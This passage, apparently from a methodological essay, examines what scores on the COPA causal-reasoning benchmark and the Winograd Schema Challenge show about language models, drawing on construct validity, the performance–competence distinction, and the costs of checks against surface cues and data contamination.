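People disagree about whether that program had any causal knowledge. COPA was meant to separate causal relations from mere association. A falling barometer goes with an approaching storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't bring rain. Someone who knows only that the two go together can't tell which one to change to affect the other. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* acknowledges that COPA "can be largely solved with associative reasoning", so a high score is weaker evidence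 of anything beyond that.

Words are associated partly because the events they describe are causally related. Gordon and colleagues' word counts from weblog stories worked fairly well, probably because people who write about a broken toe tend to mention what broke it. COPA requires only choosing the more plausible event, and people do this partly by knowing that dropped hammers go with broken toes. Using that knowledge doesn't seem like cheating in the way that preferring "a" to "the" would be, although it falls short of knowing what would happen if nobody had dropped the hammer.

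Chi and colleagues distinguish two levels of causal reasoning. "Level-1" reasoning retrieves causal knowledge from the model's parameters or its input text, while "level-2" reasoning works out causal knowledge that may be new. They argue that language models can do only level-1 reasoning, partly because a model predicts each word from the words before it, and the order of words often differs from the order of cause and effect.

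Generating text one word at a time doesn't clearly rule out causal reasoning, even though word order can differ from causal order. In "The school closed because it rained", the effect comes first, but a model that has processed the whole sentence can still represent the rain as the cause. People also produce sentences one word at a time. The low scores on CausalProbe don't prove that models can't reason causally either, since people also found its questions harder and the models date from 2024 or earlier.

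The distinction between retrieving an answer and deducing it is still useful. Most adults probably answer the toe question by retrieval. Chi and colleagues accept that retrieval is fast and suits simple cases, and COPA consists of simple cases. A perfect score would therefore be fairly weak evidence that a person could work out an unfamiliar causal relation, and it can't be better evidence about a machine. A high score can support the more modest claim that a model has a lot of everyday causal knowledge.

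### Performance and competence

A score can also understate what a system knows. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from linguistics between what a system knows (competence) and what it does when tested (performance). For example, a native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows that the past tense of "swim" is "swam".

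Researchers who study infants and animals try to remove obstacles that can hide an ability. Babies look longer at a puppet show in which an object floats in mid-air, so they know something about gravity, even though their poor control of their hands makes them drop their toys. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but not the grammar. His failure is better evidence of a missing ability than a chimpanzee's failure to speak, because signing doesn't depend on the vocal tract.

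A model can score higher on COPA than its knowledge justifies if it relies on surface cues. It can also score lower if it prefers common phrases, as Holtzman and colleagues found with GPT-3. The answer format may matter too. Roemmele and Gordon had each model complete a sentence with the number of the better alternative, so BLOOM's 57.6% could mean that it knew few of the answers or that it was bad at connecting an answer to its number.

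Researchers disagree about how to interpret a failure. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) warns against crediting machines with too much, and gives Clever Hans as the classic example. It also cites image classifiers that misidentify objects after changes too small for people to see, and takes this as proof that their vision differs from ours. Firestone is more cautious, because people and machines don't receive the same input. Human sight is sharp only at the centre, while a classifier may receive the whole picture in equal detail, so a change we can't see may be easy for it to detect.

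Firestone suggests testing people under the same constraints as the machine, which would be easy to do with COPA. Volunteers could study a few hundred solved questions with the premises removed, then try to answer new ones, also without premises. Nobody seems to have done this. If people also reached 60%, the cue would probably be something like general plausibility, which people notice too. If they stayed at chance (50%), RoBERTa's 59.6% would more likely reflect patterns of wording that people don't notice.

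### Construct validity

Psychologists have long had to interpret tests of traits that nobody can observe directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, call such a trait a construct. An employer who only wants to predict job performance can check whether the test predicts it. Someone who claims that the test measures an underlying trait also needs evidence against other explanations of the scores, which is the problem of construct validity.

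Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. Its author says it measures proneness to anxiety, but it might measure academic ambition. In further studies, the test correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness. Its correlations with social class and career aims are negligible, which counts against ambition. Together, these results make the ambition explanation hard to maintain, though no single result proves that the test measures proneness to anxiety.

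*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies this approach to benchmarks. Tests of the same ability should agree with each other (convergent validity), and the pattern of correlations should distinguish them from tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). The simplest model treats each score as a mixture:

score of model i on test j = λⱼ × (ability of model i) + error

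The loading λⱼ measures how strongly test j reflects the shared ability. If scores are standardised and errors are independent, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings.

Some evidence from another test agrees with COPA scores. Roemmele and Gordon had each model answer questions it had generated, and counted how often it chose the alternative it had generated as the correct answer. The rate ranged from 50.5% for Falcon 7B to 85.8% for Llama 2 70B, and the models ranked in almost the same order as on COPA, with a correlation of 0.97.

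Discriminant evidence is harder to get because stronger language models tend to do better on nearly everything. A correlation between two causal tests may reflect general ability, or skill with the format if both are multiple-choice. For COPA, the best discriminant evidence is experimental. Training on balanced data removed most of the gap between Easy and Hard scores but hardly changed overall accuracy, which is evidence against cues as the main explanation for that accuracy.

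*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reports a review of 445 language model benchmarks by 29 experts. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers gave evidence of construct validity, meaning evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Of the papers that defined what they were measuring, 47.8% used a contested definition. These figures are approximate because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.524).

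COPA does fairly well by these standards. It has a human baseline, and Gordon's web page offers a program that tests whether two systems' scores differ significantly. It does badly on contamination because the test answers are public. The page relies on researchers' honesty and warns that unethical practices "can ruin your career". This may deter a person from training on the test set, but it doesn't prevent a web crawler from collecting the file by accident.

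Bean and colleagues also advise developers to test background knowledge separately when a benchmark requires it but isn't meant to measure it. For COPA, this would mean deciding whether knowing that a hammer can injure a toe is background to causal reasoning or causal reasoning itself, and the scores can't show which it is.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Even when a benchmark's answers contain no usable cues, people can be unsure what passing it shows. Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, which uses pairs of nearly identical sentences, as a better test of understanding than the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. In the only contest, held in 2016, the best of six programs scored 58% on 60 related pronoun questions. By the end of 2019, the best published accuracy on 273 of the original questions was 90.1%.

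Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) concluded in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that the test was easy for people and easy to score, but failed to measure common sense. Two of them, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had helped develop it. They admit that others had warned them. Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis in 2011 that the challenge would attract clever tricks for one narrow kind of problem. At a conference in 2012, another researcher asked whether passing the test would alone convince them that a system was intelligent.

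They say their main mistake was to assume that a machine must solve a problem the way people do. People seem to use common sense to work out what "it" refers to, so they thought machines would need common sense too. The questions also covered too little. A few hundred sentences could hardly touch on ethics, crafts or farming, and 37 of the 273 could be answered by simple word association. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and something needs to be "repaired", a word associated with roofs rather than trees.

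Some of this looks like hindsight. If no score would have persuaded the test's creators, the score could never have been evidence. But Kocijan and colleagues also had a better reason: language models still made gross errors about everyday matters. A high score on a good test of common sense should predict fewer such errors, and in 2022 a high score on this test apparently did not. That finding applies to the systems of the time and could change as models improve.

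The parallel with COPA is close. Roemmele and Gordon describe its near-perfect scores as part of the normal life cycle of benchmarks, in which harder tests replace solved ones. The field does work this way, but building a harder test doesn't establish what a high score on the old one meant. The Winograd questions show that removing every cue from COPA's alternatives wouldn't establish it either.

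### Checks and what they cost

A score is good evidence of an ability if models without the ability would rarely achieve it. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds after the score = odds before × P(score | ability) / P(score | no ability)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of models with causal knowledge would score above 95% on COPA, and that 30% of models without it would do so by relying on memory or surface cues. A score above 95% then triples the odds that a model has the knowledge. If a better test cuts the 30% to 5%, passing it multiplies the odds by 18. But if that test is also so hard that only 20% of models with the knowledge pass, passing it multiplies the odds by only 4. Checks are therefore most useful when they prevent models from passing through memory or cues without making the questions more difficult.

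| Check | What it helps to rule out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Error bars and a review of the errors | Chance and faulty questions | A few hours |
| Answer-only test | Cues in the alternatives | A little computing |
| Mirrored questions, scored in pairs | Cues in the alternatives | Computing, or 500 new premises |
| Cause-and-effect pairs (BCOPA-CE) | Ignoring the direction of causation | A little computing |
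| New, unpublished questions | Memorised answers | Expert time and paid raters |
| Written explanations | Right answers for bad reasons | Grading |

The easiest checks need no new test questions. Llama 2 70B's score of 97.6% has a standard error of about 0.7 points, and someone could read its 12 wrong answers in an hour. If most of them turned out to be on ambiguous questions, the score would understate the model's knowledge. For answer-only tests, Chizhov and colleagues also tried replacing the question with meaningless filler text, a sensible precaution in case the model handles a prompt with no question poorly.

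Balanced COPA can serve as a ready-made test for models that haven't trained on COPA's development questions. A model would get credit only for solving both questions in a pair. Guessing would solve 25% of the pairs, and a fixed rule that ignores the premise would solve none. The drawback is that Balanced COPA's questions have been public since 2019, and BCOPA-CE's since 2021, so models may have trained on them.

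Mirroring the official test set would require writing 500 new premises, but checking them would be cheap, as it was for Balanced COPA. Kavumba and colleagues paid workers 10 cents a task. If each task was a single question, as their published form suggests, collecting three answers to each of 200 questions cost $60 before fees.

Creating new questions takes more work, even if a language model drafts them. Only 46.3% of Llama 2 70B's drafts were valid, so an expert would have to screen about 1,080 drafts to get 500 valid questions. Roemmele and Gordon paid each outside rater $6 for 50 questions. About 88% of the questions that passed their expert also passed two raters, so the raters for 500 valid questions would cost roughly $136. By the stricter standard of COPA's own author, the expert would need to screen about 1,700 drafts. Writing questions by hand can be even slower. Davis wrote about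 three Winograd schemas an hour, and at that rate 500 would take 167 hours, though COPA questions are probably quicker to write. The new questions would also have to stay unpublished, or the next generation of models might train on them.

A model's explanations would give the most direct view of its reasons, but a model can invent a good explanation for an answer it reached in some other way. Explanations also take a lot of work to grade, because many different ones can be correct. The Winograd challenge does not require them because its creators saw no clear way to judge them. Kocijan and colleagues suspect that if the challenge had required explanations, their paper would have been about the difficulty of grading.
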